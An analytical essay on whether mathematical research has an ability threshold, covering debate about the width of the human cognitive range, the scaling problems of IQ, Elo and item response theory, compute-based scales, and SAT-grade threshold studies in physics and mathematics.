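# Capability thresholds in mathematics and the returns to greater intelligence

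## The claim and where it comes from

People at every level of skill do most kinds of mental work. Almost anyone can tell a story, plan a journey or add up a bill, though abler people do so faster or with fewer mistakes. Mathematical research seems different, because most people have never proved anything that mathematicians did not already know, and it is hard to see how they could. Such research is the usual example of a task with a *threshold*, a level of ability below which success is practically nil. People disagree about where this threshold lies and how much a mind gains by rising further above it.

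In this debate, ability, or intelligence, means whatever makes a mind better across many mental tasks. It has no agreed natural unit, so it is hard to say how much more of it one person has than another. Capability is what a mind can do on a given task, and we can measure it by success rate or output. The returns to intelligence are how much capability a further increase in ability adds. The human range is the span from the weakest to the best humans on a task.

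### The village idiot next to Einstein

Much of the argument goes back to a drawing popularised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It shows a scale of intelligence with a mouse towards the left, a chimpanzee further along, and then the "village idiot" and Einstein almost on top of each other, with a lot of empty line to their right. Yudkowsky put the two people close together because he was comparing brain designs, and any two human brains have the same parts in the same arrangement, apart from some minor genetic differences. Everyday intuition spreads them across most of the scale. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

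A pseudonymous master's student in theoretical computer science, DragonGod, made a similar complaint in *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum*, posted on the online forum LessWrong by early January 2023. DragonGod claimed that in many fields the median practitioner is much closer to a complete beginner than to the best in the world. Mathematics headed the list, followed by theoretical physics, fiction, programming, music, StarCraft and invention in general. For some feats, DragonGod compared the best with the median human, who may never have practised the field. DragonGod argued that the median human could not have invented general relativity before 1920 and cannot solve a major open problem in mathematics, or even contribute usefully to one, and so is closer to an infant or a chimpanzee than to the people who can. DragonGod guessed that the gaps differ by orders of magnitude and used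 chess as an illustration. Much of the discussion was about whether chess ratings support any such figure.

DragonGod asked the question for a practical reason. People who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, want to know how long the world will have between AI capable enough to matter economically and AI capable enough to threaten human survival. The wider the human range, the longer AI may spend inside it, useful but not yet overwhelming, and the more people may learn before AI passes beyond it. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum*, DragonGod listed three things that depend on the width of the range: whether researchers can find and fix faults in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive, whether progress on alignment can get ahead of progress in capability and stay ahead, and how robust an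 alignment method has to be as the system grows more capable.

A narrow human range gives less reason than it seems to expect AI to cross it quickly. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace 2015) rejects the argument that, because the slowest and sharpest humans have nearly identical brains, humans must occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and AI will cross it very quickly. Grace replies that the sharpest humans need not have a better design and may just be better copies of the same one. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A slow car with a broken fuel tank needs only an afternoon's work to go very fast, because nearly all the design effort has already been done. Someone building a first car from nothing needs perhaps two centuries to get past two miles an hour. Grace also notes that a dead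 person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet machines passed the level of dead humans long ago without quickly passing the living.

Grace also offered an explanation for why people would differ greatly in intelligence, however hard it is to design a better mind. The balance between new harmful mutations and the natural selection that removes them may largely determine how spread out human intelligence is. A commenter in DragonGod's thread took a similar view, arguing that because it is far easier to damage a brain than to improve one, human performance will range from near zero to the human peak, wherever that peak lies. On this account, a wide human range is no evidence of whether the best humans are near the limit of what is possible or far from it. *The range of human intelligence*, from AI Impacts, the forecasting project that also published Grace's essay, similarly concludes that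 the human range looks large compared with the space below it on tasks people care about, and that one can infer very little about the pace of AI without knowing where the variation comes from.

### The circularity objection

One commenter undercut DragonGod's strongest examples, relativity and the great open problems, by pointing out that they are on the list precisely because they sit at or above the extreme top end of human ability. Even if all humans were almost equal in ability, there would still be some problems that only the very best could manage. Those problems would be the famous ones, and the median person would still fail at all of them. The median person's failure is therefore not evidence of how wide the human range is.

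DragonGod accepted this and tried again with whole activities instead of single feats. One example was research in pure mathematics or algorithms, including both easy and hard questions. DragonGod's impression was that dumb humans cannot do it at all, and that median humans could contribute something but are much closer to the dumb humans than to the best. A commenter found that reasonable and restated it in a form worth testing. Mathematical research, the commenter suggested, seems to need a minimum of ability that lies within the human range, while performance on quite a lot of other tasks improves more or less linearly with ability, starting far below the human level.

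The claim is still partly circular. Research, by definition, means finding what other researchers have not found, so the ability it requires depends on how able the other people in the field are. If everyone alive became twice as good at mathematics overnight, the easy results would be gone within a few years, and the new threshold would again fall within the range of living people's ability. But the need for novelty cannot fully explain the threshold, because new results are easy to find in some fields. Someone can add to ornithology by carefully counting the birds in a marsh nobody has surveyed, which takes patience and good eyesight. Mathematics offers few contributions of that sort, so if the claim is right, the explanation must lie partly in what mathematical work consists of, and not only in the competition.

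Training could also be producing the effect. Schools have since shown that the median human can learn to read and do written arithmetic, but a thousand years ago the median human could do neither, and an observer might well have concluded that literacy had a threshold high in the human range. The commenter who raised this suggested comparing how quickly different minds learn the same new task, and had found one paper from the 1960s on the "oddity problem", in which the learner picks out the odd object in a set. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, chimpanzees 1,310, children of four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The commenter concluded that the best and worst humans are about as far apart as the worst humans and the monkeys. That is true of the differences in trials (622 and 710) but not of the ratios, since the best humans learned more than five times as fast as the children, and the children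 not quite twice as fast as the monkeys. The comparison also uses small children as the worst humans, so some of the human gap may be due to age. One old experiment on one simple task is weak evidence either way.

The surviving claim does not require people to differ enormously in ability, either. Another participant recalled figures that the psychologist David Wechsler collected in 1935 for human capacities that have a true scale, such as running speed. The ratio between the best and the worst person in a thousand was surprisingly often only two or three to one. Yet most people publish no papers, while the most prolific person in a thousand probably publishes more than a hundred. The participant suggested that such output may be a product of several factors, such as intelligence, ideas and hard work. If three factors each vary threefold, their product can vary 27-fold. Modest differences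 between people can then lead to very large differences in output, with or without a threshold.

### What would lie above the best humans

After stating the threshold claim, the same commenter asked how far the departure from linearity extends, and whether a somewhat superhuman mind, otherwise much like a human one, would have mathematical insights completely beyond the most capable humans. "Somewhat superhuman" is best taken to mean above the best human by a margin comparable to the differences among humans.

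The commenter thought a yes would suggest that the human range in mathematics is fairly narrow and happens to contain the minimum ability needed. The best mathematicians would then be only slightly above that minimum, and another step as large as the one between a good mathematician and a great one would make much more possible. If the answer is no, humans probably already cover much of the possible range of performance. The commenter found both answers plausible, though they may not be the only possibilities. A stranger possibility was that some tasks require more ability than any human has ever had. People would have trouble even noticing such a task, because it would not look to them like something anyone could do.

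"Completely beyond" could mean that no human would have found the insight, or that no human could follow it even after a patient explanation. The second is much more demanding, since plenty of mathematicians understand proofs they could never have discovered. In *Why Do People Think Humans Are Stupid*, DragonGod asked about something like the second sense, whether an AI could think a thought that no human could ever understand. Someone replied that the distinction between qualitative and quantitative superiority is a distraction, because a system powerful enough to destroy humanity would be no less dangerous if people could follow its thoughts. That seems right about danger, but the distinction is central to the question about mathematics.

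### Soft floors and soft ceilings

Another participant in the original thread did not treat mathematics as special. In this participant's view, most mental tasks require a minimum amount of brainpower, and some also have a maximum, beyond which more brainpower barely helps because the task is already going about as well as it can. The largest single gain comes from becoming able to do the task at all. After that, each increment matters a lot until the maximum, if there is one.

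Many minima seem to fall between the village idiot and Einstein because of which tasks people find interesting. Nobody would treat a task as a test of intellect if everyone could do it easily, and hardly anyone would think of a task that even an Einstein could not do. This is the circularity objection again, but here it explains the pattern. It predicts that on any task with a reputation for difficulty, the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and a good share of the population will all bunch together at the bottom, with Einstein some way above them. But some of the tasks that nearly all humans can do separate chimpanzees from mice. So a task that appears to reward ability steadily across the human range may have its minimum below that range.

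The participant added that these limits are usually soft, that brainpower is not really one quantity, and that most interesting tasks require several skills, each with a different minimum. *The Experience of Maxing Out One's Cognitive Horsepower*, a first-person essay on learning pure mathematics at graduate level, illustrates a soft limit. The writer could always learn more, but the time and effort it took "began to skyrocket". The writer attributes this partly to teaching that included too little well-chosen practice, although a couple of fellow learners managed with hardly any support. If that is typical, better teaching would shift the point at which the effort starts to rise steeply, by different amounts for different people.

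### Three curves

On a graph with ability along the bottom and capability up the side, the simplest line is a straight one, where each step in ability adds the same amount of capability. Sorting letters by postcode is roughly like this. A quick sorter gets through more letters than a slow one, but even a very slow sorter is useful if they can read a postcode.

Another is S-shaped: flat, then steep, then flat again. This shape doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Suppose each step in ability multiplies the odds of solving a certain problem by ten. Someone whose odds are 1 to 1,000 succeeds about 0.1% of the time. Further steps raise the success rate to about 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. Most of the increase happens in the two steps from 9% to 91%, so an observer who saw only the success rates would report a threshold. This steep but continuous rise is a *soft threshold*. The upper bend is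 the soft maximum, and any success rate that gets close to 100% must have one.

The remaining curve keeps getting steeper. It fits output better than success rates, because a count of theorems, unlike a success rate, is not capped at 100%. The problems that other mathematicians failed to solve are still open, so someone slightly more able than all their colleagues may solve many of them, and a small lead in ability then produces a huge lead in results.

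Short stretches of these curves are hard to tell apart. The lower half of an S-curve gets steadily steeper, its middle is close to a straight line, and people span only a limited range of ability. Records of human performance could therefore fit an S-curve that flattens just above the best mathematicians as well as they fit a curve that keeps climbing. The commenter's "yes" means that the best humans are on a part of the curve that is still rising steeply, and "no" means that they have already passed the upper bend.

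## What "linear" means when ability has no natural unit

The shape of a graph of capability against ability depends on how the ability axis is spaced. Length has a natural spacing because two one-metre rods placed end to end make two metres, but there is no comparable way to add the abilities of two minds. Anyone who calls the returns to intelligence linear must therefore choose a scale first, and a free choice of scale can make almost any rising curve straight.

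### What an IQ score tells you

IQ, the obvious candidate for a unit of ability, measures rank. Test-makers try their questions on a large sample of people and convert the raw scores into a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About two-thirds of people then score between 85 and 115. A score of 130 puts someone ahead of about 98% of people, but it does not measure how much more ability they have than the average person.

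Dividing IQ scores doesn't measure relative ability. In DragonGod's thread, one participant divided 160 and 70 by 100 and concluded that someone four standard deviations above average is 1.6 times as able as the average person, and someone two below is 0.7 times as able. DragonGod replied that the 15 points per standard deviation come from the conversion, and that nobody knows what difference in underlying ability they represent. If the test-makers had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would have scored 1.8 and 0.6 times the average.

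Psychologists sort scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful, following a scheme by S. S. Stevens. On an ordinal scale, only the order counts. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* (2025) gives the example of the Mohs scale of hardness, which runs from 1 to 10 according to which minerals a substance can scratch. The step from 9 to 10 need not be the same amount of hardness as the step from 3 to 4. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

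IQ has no true zero, though the psychologist L. L. Thurstone announced a discovery about the variability of intelligence in *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement* that he thought would locate one. A relationship can be linear without a true zero, just as a line that is straight in Celsius stays straight in Fahrenheit. An interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability, would be enough, but people disagree about whether IQ is one. RIOT IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025), a page on an IQ-test site, treats the scores as interval measurements. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* puts them "at best" on an ordinal scale. *Educational assessment without numbers* warns that if the statistical model behind a test is wrong, its results may only reflect the arithmetic of the model. The sceptics seem to have the stronger case, since converting results to a bell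 curve would produce equally tidy scores however the underlying abilities were spaced.

The psychologist Joel Michell goes further in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, where he considers the possibility that abilities can be ordered but aren't amounts of anything. Each degree of ability would then differ in kind from the others, so there would be no correct spacing between them, and a way of teaching that helps at one degree might do nothing at another.

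### What relabelling cannot do

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev sort 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 letters an hour, and prove 0, 0, 1 and 10 new theorems over their careers. If we space them evenly along the ability axis, letter sorting is a straight line, while theorem proving is flat at first and then rises steeply. To make theorem proving linear, we would have to put Dev nine times as far from Cara as Cara is from Ben, and put Ann and Ben at the same point, although Ben sorts twice as fast. Letter sorting would then no longer be a straight line, because the much larger gap between Cara and Dev would still correspond to only 500 more letters an hour.

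The same holds in general. Write f(x) and g(x) for what a mind of ability x can do at two tasks. A new scale for ability can straighten both curves only if g(x) = c·f(x) + d for some constants c and d, that is, if the curves already have the same shape. So "mathematics has non-linear returns" means little by itself, but "mathematics has a differently shaped curve from letter sorting" can be true or false whatever the scale. One way to check is to plot the number of theorems each person proves against the number of letters they sort, which leaves ability out.

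The comparison has two weak points. First, it works only if performance on the other task still improves with ability at the level where mathematics starts to be possible. If everyone from Ben upwards sorted letters equally fast, we couldn't use letter sorting to decide how far apart to place Ben, Cara and Dev, and we could make the rise in theorems as gentle or as sudden as we liked.

The other weak point is the vertical axis, which people can relabel too. The loss measures a language model's errors in predicting text, and it falls as researchers use more computation in training. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* calls the reciprocal of the loss accuracy, which grows as the 1/20th power of computation. For a model that starts at 1 on both measures, three successive tenfold increases in computation cut the loss by 0.109, 0.097 and 0.086, which looks like diminishing returns. The accuracy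 of the same models rises by 0.122, 0.137 and 0.154, which looks like increasing returns. The choice of measure can also make AI progress look sudden.

Zeros survive rescaling better. If Ann and Ben could never prove anything, they would stay at the bottom, below Cara, however either axis was stretched. But a chance of one in a million can't be distinguished from zero in any realistic number of attempts, and a scale that spreads out small chances would place it far below one in a thousand. A threshold below which the chance of success is "practically nil" therefore depends on which chances someone decides are too small to matter.

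### Two gaps on a chess scale

Chess ratings are based on players' results against each other, so they seem to provide a unit of ability. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 10^(d/400) times as much, where a win counts one and a draw a half. A 400-point lead therefore corresponds to a ratio of 10 to 1. DragonGod had claimed that the gap between Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and the median human is 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median human and a dumb one. The participant who had described soft minimums and maximums disputed this, and offered rough ratings of 0 for random moves, 1000 for the median player and 2850 for Carlsen.

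| How to measure the gap | Random play to median | Median to Carlsen | Upper gap divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating points | 1,000 | 1,850 | 1.85 |
| Odds | 10^2.5, or about 316 to 1 | 10^4.625, or about 42,000 to 1 | about 133 |
| Stronger player's share of the points | 99.7% | 99.998% | about 1.003 |

DragonGod defended odds as the measure of ability, arguing that an Elo rating is a logarithm, like the decibel scale for sound. On this view, equal steps in rating stand for ever larger steps in the underlying ability, so one should undo the logarithm before comparing gaps. The other participant doubted that any such underlying quantity exists. If you score ten times as many points as I do when we play, and Joe scores ten times as many as you do, then the gap between Joe and me consists of two equal gaps. It is natural to call it twice as big as either one, but by odds it is ten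 times as big. Similarly, a player who gains 50 rating points from puzzles and another 50 from studying openings has improved twice as much as from the puzzles alone, although the odds have risen only from 1.33 to 1.78.

The second participant is right for the purposes of a diagram. People read a line by adding up distances along it, and rating points add while odds multiply. Measured by odds, the gap from the median player to Carlsen is 133 times the gap below the median. But two copies of the lower gap, at 1,000 points each, don't fit inside the upper one, because someone 2,000 points above the median would be rated 3000 and would beat Carlsen. DragonGod's figure of 133 correctly describes results, but it can't be a length on a line from the village idiot to Einstein.

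A rating point is still not a natural unit of thought. The median human does not play chess, but the second participant guessed that they might reach 800 after a month of casual play, which would change the ratio from 1.85 to about 2.6. The same participant pointed out that Carlsen might well be a hundred times better than the median player on other measures, such as the time needed to find a good new opening move. Elo ratings also rely on the assumption that odds multiply along any chain of opponents, which nobody can check for a random mover against a world champion.

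The second participant in the thread also understated the chess engine Stockfish 15's lead over Carlsen. They put the engine's rating at about 3620, called its lead "600ish" points, and concluded that it was 13 times better than the best human. The lead is 770 points, which gives odds of about 84 to 1. The larger gap supports the participant's own claim that there is plenty of room at the top, although Carlsen is still much closer in rating points to the engine than to the median player.

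More recent engines have higher ratings, but they earned them against other engines, so the ratings don't belong on the human scale. Stockfish 17.1 leads the May 2026 blitz list from CCRL (2026), a group that tests engines against each other, with 3792. Subtracting Carlsen's 2850 would give 942 points and odds of about 226 to 1. A February list from CCRL (2026) has Stockfish 18 at 4103, but for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The Stockfish developers write in their FAQ that rating the program on a human scale has become "almost impossible", because humans are now too far behind to give a usable measurement. A contributor to the computer-chess forum thread *elo ratings in stockfish* adds that engine lists are known to exaggerate differences in human terms. Engines certainly beat Carlsen, but the odds are not known even to within a factor of two.

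### Steep curves and shallow ones

Test designers use a close relative of the Elo formula, with a question in place of the opponent. In *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*, Thurstone in 1925 was already placing questions and children on one scale. A question that half of all seven-year-olds can answer sits at the average seven-year-old's level. The modern version, item response theory, gives the chance P that a person answers correctly:

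P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. When θ equals b, the chance of success is 50%, and a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Each unit of ability adds a to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Elo uses the same curve, with the opponent's rating as b and a equal to about 0.0058 per rating point.

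The same person can have very different chances of success on two questions with the same difficulty, b, if their curves differ in steepness, a. Someone one unit below b succeeds 27% of the time if a is 1, but only 1.8% of the time if a is 4. One unit above b, the chances are 73% and 98.2%. Going from a 10% chance to a 90% chance takes about 4.4 units of ability when a is 1 and about 1.1 when a is 4. A threshold is then a steep curve. If proving new theorems had a high a and a high b, most people would practically never do it, and those who could would be only a little further along the ability scale.

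Doubling the number of units on the ability axis would halve both values of a, so one would still be four times the other. Stretching the axis unevenly would distort the curves, but two questions of equal difficulty would still differ in steepness, because the stretching affects both alike at every point. If the questions differ in difficulty, the steeper curve could become the shallower one. For example, stretching the top of the scale and squeezing the bottom could flatten a steep curve high on the scale and steepen a shallow one lower down.

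Item response theory avoids this by choosing a spacing on which the curves for all the questions have this form at once. Such a spacing may not exist for a given set of answers. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* develops a way to check whether test data support more than an ordering of people. A popular version of the theory, the Rasch model, gives every question the same a. *Causal Rasch models* defends it against Michell's doubts by comparing the measurement of reading ability to taking a temperature. A test built on the Rasch model is no use for finding thresholds, because the model assumes that no question has a steeper curve than any other.

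### A scale from outside psychology

Another proposal is to base the scale on compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. This involves training models with increasing amounts of compute and plotting their success on each task against the logarithm of compute. Compute has a true zero and a unit that does not depend on any test, so people can draw the graph without first agreeing on what intelligence is. According to the proposal, success on most tests follows an S-shaped curve, rising from under 10% to over 90% as compute grows about tenfold, though the increase needed usually ranges from roughly threefold to a hundredfold.

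On an IQ test built with item response theory, the chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. The proposer matches this range to the corresponding range in compute, which gives 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in compute, with anything from 25 to 100 plausible. People from three standard deviations below average to three above span 90 IQ points. At 50 points per tenfold increase, that span corresponds to a factor of about 60 in compute, and the plausible rates give factors from 8 to 4,000. The proposer admits that human brains differ far less than this in raw processing, and suggests that the rest may come from differences in efficiency or in how much of the brain takes part in abstract thought.

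The logarithm has some independent support. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) explains that the loss of machine-learning models tends to follow a power law, so each further improvement requires multiplying the data or the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by a constant factor. A logarithmic scale suits that pattern because it turns equal factors into equal steps. But the main argument for the logarithm is that it makes the success curves symmetrical and about equally wide. On an axis of plain compute, the same curves are lopsided, and those for harder tasks are much wider. Choosing the axis that makes the curves tidy is reasonable, but it relabels the scale as the earlier examples did, and it cannot show that intelligence "really" grows with the logarithm.

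A critic of the proposal also objected that people build and publish AI tests that are neither hopeless nor already solved, and adjust the difficulty so that the tests last a while. The regular widths may therefore reflect test design more than minds. Compute is also less of an outside standard than it sounds, because the proposal uses "effective compute", which gives credit for better training methods. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* cites the usual definition, the extra scale that a model would have needed to perform as well without the new methods. Effective compute is thus defined partly by the performance it was supposed to explain.

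Comparing tasks is still useful. Researchers could train a series of models by one method, changing only the compute, and see whether proving theorems goes from hopeless to reliable over a narrower range of compute than, say, translation does. The answer would hold for those models, and extending it to people would require a separate argument.

### Two or three times

Some human capacities have natural units, so we can ask how far apart people are. The essayist Gwern brought up the 1935 ratios of two or three to one in DragonGod's thread. Wechsler (1935), in *The Range of Human Capacities*, examined some ninety large sets of measurements, comparing the 2nd person with the 999th in every thousand to exclude the most extreme cases. Stephenson (1936), in a review also titled *The Range of Human Capacities*, lists some of the ratios, including 1.04 for body temperature, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02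 for the high jump, 2.44 for body weight, 2.50 for card sorting and 3.81 for a hard learning task. Gwern's summary fits physical performance and simple mental tasks, but many bodily measurements vary less and the hardest mental task in the list varies more.

Wechsler's list also gives a ratio of 2.30 for IQ, but the method breaks down there because the ratio depends on the average and standard deviation chosen for the scale. On today's scale, the 2nd and 999th people in a thousand score about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If the average were 500 and the standard deviation 100, the ratio for the same two people would be 3.7.

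Stephenson admired the book but made a similar complaint. About 400 students a year took an intelligence test for entrance to University College London, and their scores ranged from 50 to 400, a ratio of eight. More time and more questions would have raised the ratio, because the slow students would hardly have added to their scores. He wrote that everything depends on what one takes to be "units of amount". He trusted the small ratios for physical traits but expected much larger ones for mental abilities.

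Wechsler's figures also describe what people can do now, not the most they could reach. *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, a commentary from the psychologist Eric Turkheimer's Genetics and Human Agency project, points out that Wechsler used "capacity" to mean present ability. A person's potential can be much higher. Gwern noted that most people can repeat only four or five digits backwards, with little variation, yet memory performers train themselves to hold hundreds.

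Wechsler thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person but produces vastly more as a result. This is close to the threshold claim, but his ratios cannot establish it. Nobody has a unit for the ability to prove theorems, and a factor of 2.5 in card sorting doesn't provide one. Stephenson drew the opposite conclusion from small differences, that great achievements in mathematics or physics were within reach of most people with sound training and good intelligence.

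### Whether there is one scale at all

Ability may not fit on a single scale, however the units are spaced. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many kinds of goals and environments, and a mind can be good with some and hopeless with others. To get a single number, someone has to list the kinds of task, decide how much each counts, and add up the results. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible one would give a very different number.

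Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines superhuman performance with mistakes that hardly any person would make. They don't think a program must be far below us because it confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle, as a single scale of intelligence would imply. They point out that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence. They are also unconvinced by a language model's high IQ score, because even if such scores go along with wider abilities in humans, they may not in AI.

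The objection weakens the threshold claim only a little when the claim is about humans. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that human skills are only weakly related. A rough common ranking therefore loses less information for humans than it would for a mixed group of people, octopuses and chess programs. The claim also doesn't depend on general intelligence. One can rank students by an ordinary mathematics exam and ask whether success at research stays near zero up to some rank and then rises, while success at other work rises across all ranks.

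The objection is much more serious for an AI system. A human who has never proved a new theorem may lack something that every successful human mathematician has, but a machine might prove the same theorem with less of it and far more memory of the literature. The minimum would then depend on both the task and the kind of mind, and a machine's success would not show whether it meets the human minimum. The question in DragonGod's thread partly avoided this problem because it was about a mind "otherwise generally human-like", which today's AI systems are not.

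Even without a common scale, we can rank one mind above another if it is better at every relevant skill. If a mind were better than the best mathematicians at finding promising problems, recalling results, carrying long arguments through and noticing errors, it would rank higher however those skills were weighted. A somewhat superhuman mathematician could be such a mind, with a lead in each skill about as large as the differences among humans in that skill. If it leads in some skills and trails in others, whether it counts as superhuman depends on the weights.

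## A threshold among physics and mathematics students

University students are easier to study than researchers, because most of them took the same test before they started and all of them get grades. Hsu and Schombert (2010), in *Nonlinear Psychometric Thresholds for Physics and Mathematics*, looked for a threshold in the University of Oregon's records from 2000–2004. They compared students' scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, with their later grades in advanced courses in their main subject. The section is scored from 200 to 800. American universities average grades by counting an A as 4 and a B as 3, so a student with equal numbers of As and Bs averages 3.5, roughly what a doctoral programme expects.

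No physics or pure mathematics student with a mathematics score below about 600 reached 3.5. In history, sociology, English and biology, some students did so even with combined mathematics and reading scores below the average for all test-takers. About 75% of test-takers score below 600 in mathematics, and Hsu and Schombert estimate that a score of 600 corresponds to the top 15% of the whole population. Few physics or pure mathematics students at 600 reached 3.5, and a student probably needed a score well above 700 to have an even chance of doing so.

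### How a smooth curve produces a threshold

Few low scorers stay in physics or mathematics long enough to have a final record. Hsu and Schombert therefore also examined 826 term grades from a year-long course in calculus-based physics, which all physics students and many mathematics and chemistry students take. Average grades showed almost the same cut-off, just below 600.

They then estimated the chance that a student in each score range would get an A in a single term. Some groups were small, so they used the highest chance compatible with the number of As at the 95% confidence level. This chance rose almost linearly with the score. Hsu (2010), in the blog post *Psychometric thresholds for physics and mathematics*, wrote only that the relationship "may be linear".

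A single A does not get anyone into a doctoral programme, however. A physics student who is heading for one takes at least 16 advanced courses, and needs an A in at least 8 of them to average 3.5, assuming that all the other grades are Bs. If p is the chance of an A in each course, the chance of exactly k As is

C(16, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(16 − k)

where C(16, k) is the number of ways to choose which k courses end in an A. Adding this up for every k from 8 to 16 gives the chance of a good enough record. When p is 0.2, for example, the chance of exactly 8 As is 12,870 × 0.2^8 × 0.8^8, or 0.55%. Exactly 9 As adds 0.12%, and all the higher numbers together add about 0.02%.

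| Chance of an A in each course | Chance of at least 8 As in 16 courses |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 86% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the chance of an A in one course triples, while the chance of a good enough record rises more than 120-fold. The odds rise sixfold for the course and about 850-fold for the record, so an item response curve for the whole record would be nearly four times as steep as one for a single course. A threshold therefore appears in the records even though ability never jumps. It appears even though students can miss an A in half their courses, which is a much milder requirement than having to succeed at every step in a chain.

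The threshold depends on the 3.5 cutoff, which Hsu and Schombert admit is somewhat arbitrary. If doctoral programmes accepted an average of 3.25, 4 As and 12 Bs would be enough. A student with a 0.2 chance of an A in each course would then have a 40% chance of meeting the cutoff instead of 0.7%.

Hsu and Schombert describe their results as upper bounds, since they used the highest plausible chance of an A, counted every other grade as a B, and took the chance from an introductory course that is easier than the advanced ones. But the calculation also assumes that everyone with similar scores has the same chance of an A, which makes the result too small at the low end. If a fifth of the students in a low-scoring group work so hard that their chance is 0.6 in each course, and the others have a chance of 0.1, the average is still 0.2, but about 17% of the group will get at least 8 As. Students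 do seem to differ in this way, since the same people tended to do well in the introductory course and in advanced physics courses, with a correlation of 0.75 between the grades. Such differences would also help explain why the share of students above 3.5 never got close to 100%, even among those with very high scores.

The binomial sum therefore explains well how a steep curve can arise from a shallow one, but it cannot show that hard work is useless below 600, because it leaves out differences in how hard people work.

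### Why history looks different

History students also build up a record over many courses, so the same arithmetic applies to them. If history has no threshold, either grades in individual history courses must depend less on the score, or history teachers must give low scorers enough As to keep their chance of a good record from dropping sharply. *Data Mining the University* (Hsu and Schombert, 2010), a companion paper, has figures relevant to both explanations. The last column below is an estimate that assumes scores in each subject follow a bell curve.

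| Subject | Students | Average mathematics score | Average advanced grade | Correlation between SAT and grades | Students below 600 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 77 | 647 | 3.16 | 0.40 | 19 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 662 | 3.23 | 0.46 | 10 |
| Economics | 445 | 569 | 2.97 | 0.49 | 290 |
| English | 572 | 552 | 3.32 | 0.44 | 420 |
| History | 500 | 548 | 3.29 | 0.36 | 370 |
| Sociology | 744 | 508 | 3.18 | 0.40 | 650 |

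The correlations give little support to the idea that grades in physics and mathematics depend unusually strongly on the score. The correlation is a little lower for history, but it is the same for sociology as for physics, and economics has the highest in the table. Economics also has the lowest average grade, yet Hsu and Schombert found no threshold there.

Larger studies disagree about how much the subject matters. Shaw (2025), in *Research Evidence on the Relationship Between SAT Scores and Postsecondary STEM Success*, reports that adding SAT scores to school grades improves the prediction of first-year results by 38% for science, technology, engineering and mathematics students and by 22% for students in general. But College Board's *How AP Potential Works* gives correlations between a preliminary test and Advanced Placement exams, which are optional exams in university-level courses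 taught at high schools. The correlations are 0.63 for European history, 0.65 for introductory physics and 0.56 for calculus. The calculus figure uses only the mathematics part of the test, which may lower it, but scores clearly matter in history too.

Course choice may hide some of the dependence of grades on admission scores. In *Individual Differences in Course Choice Result in Underestimation of the Validity*, Berry and Sackett (2009) analysed more than five million grades and found that overall averages understate how well admission scores predict performance, because students pick courses of different difficulty. If history students can avoid the hardest courses more easily than physics students can, low scorers will find it easier to keep a high average in history.

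Grading standards probably matter too. Physics and sociology students get almost the same average grade, although the physics students' average mathematics score is 139 points higher. If teachers grade students partly against their classmates, a student with a score of 550 is far below the class average in physics but slightly above it in sociology. The cut-off at 600 may therefore reflect the ability of the other physics students as well as the difficulty of the subject. Hsu and Schombert guess that if English and history have a threshold, it is at a reading score of about 450, which is far below the average in both subjects.

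The simplest explanation, though, is the small number of students. *Data Mining the University* also describes a model without a threshold, in which grades depend on the sum of ability and effort, so more of one can always make up for less of the other. Under this model, given the reported averages, spreads and correlations, we would expect about one in nine students below 600 to reach 3.5, whether they study physics, mathematics or economics. That would be about 33 people in economics, enough that there would be no sign of a threshold. In physics and mathematics together it would be about three people, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 3%. This calculation is rough because it uses the correlation with the whole SAT. The absence is some evidence of a threshold, but it is less surprising than the 3% suggests because Hsu and Schombert chose 600 after seeing the lowest scores among successful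 students.

### A larger sample

Zhou, Kuncel and Sackett (2024), in *Examining the Existence of Cognitive Thresholds in Highly Quantitative College Courses*, repeated the comparison with 628 mathematics students and 526 physics students from several dozen universities. All had entered university between 2006 and 2009 and were still studying the subject in their fourth year. This time, two mathematics students and nine physics students with scores below 600 did have averages above 3.5. Zhou and colleagues still regard the threshold as replicated, because these students were only 0.3% of the mathematics students and 1.7% of the physics students.

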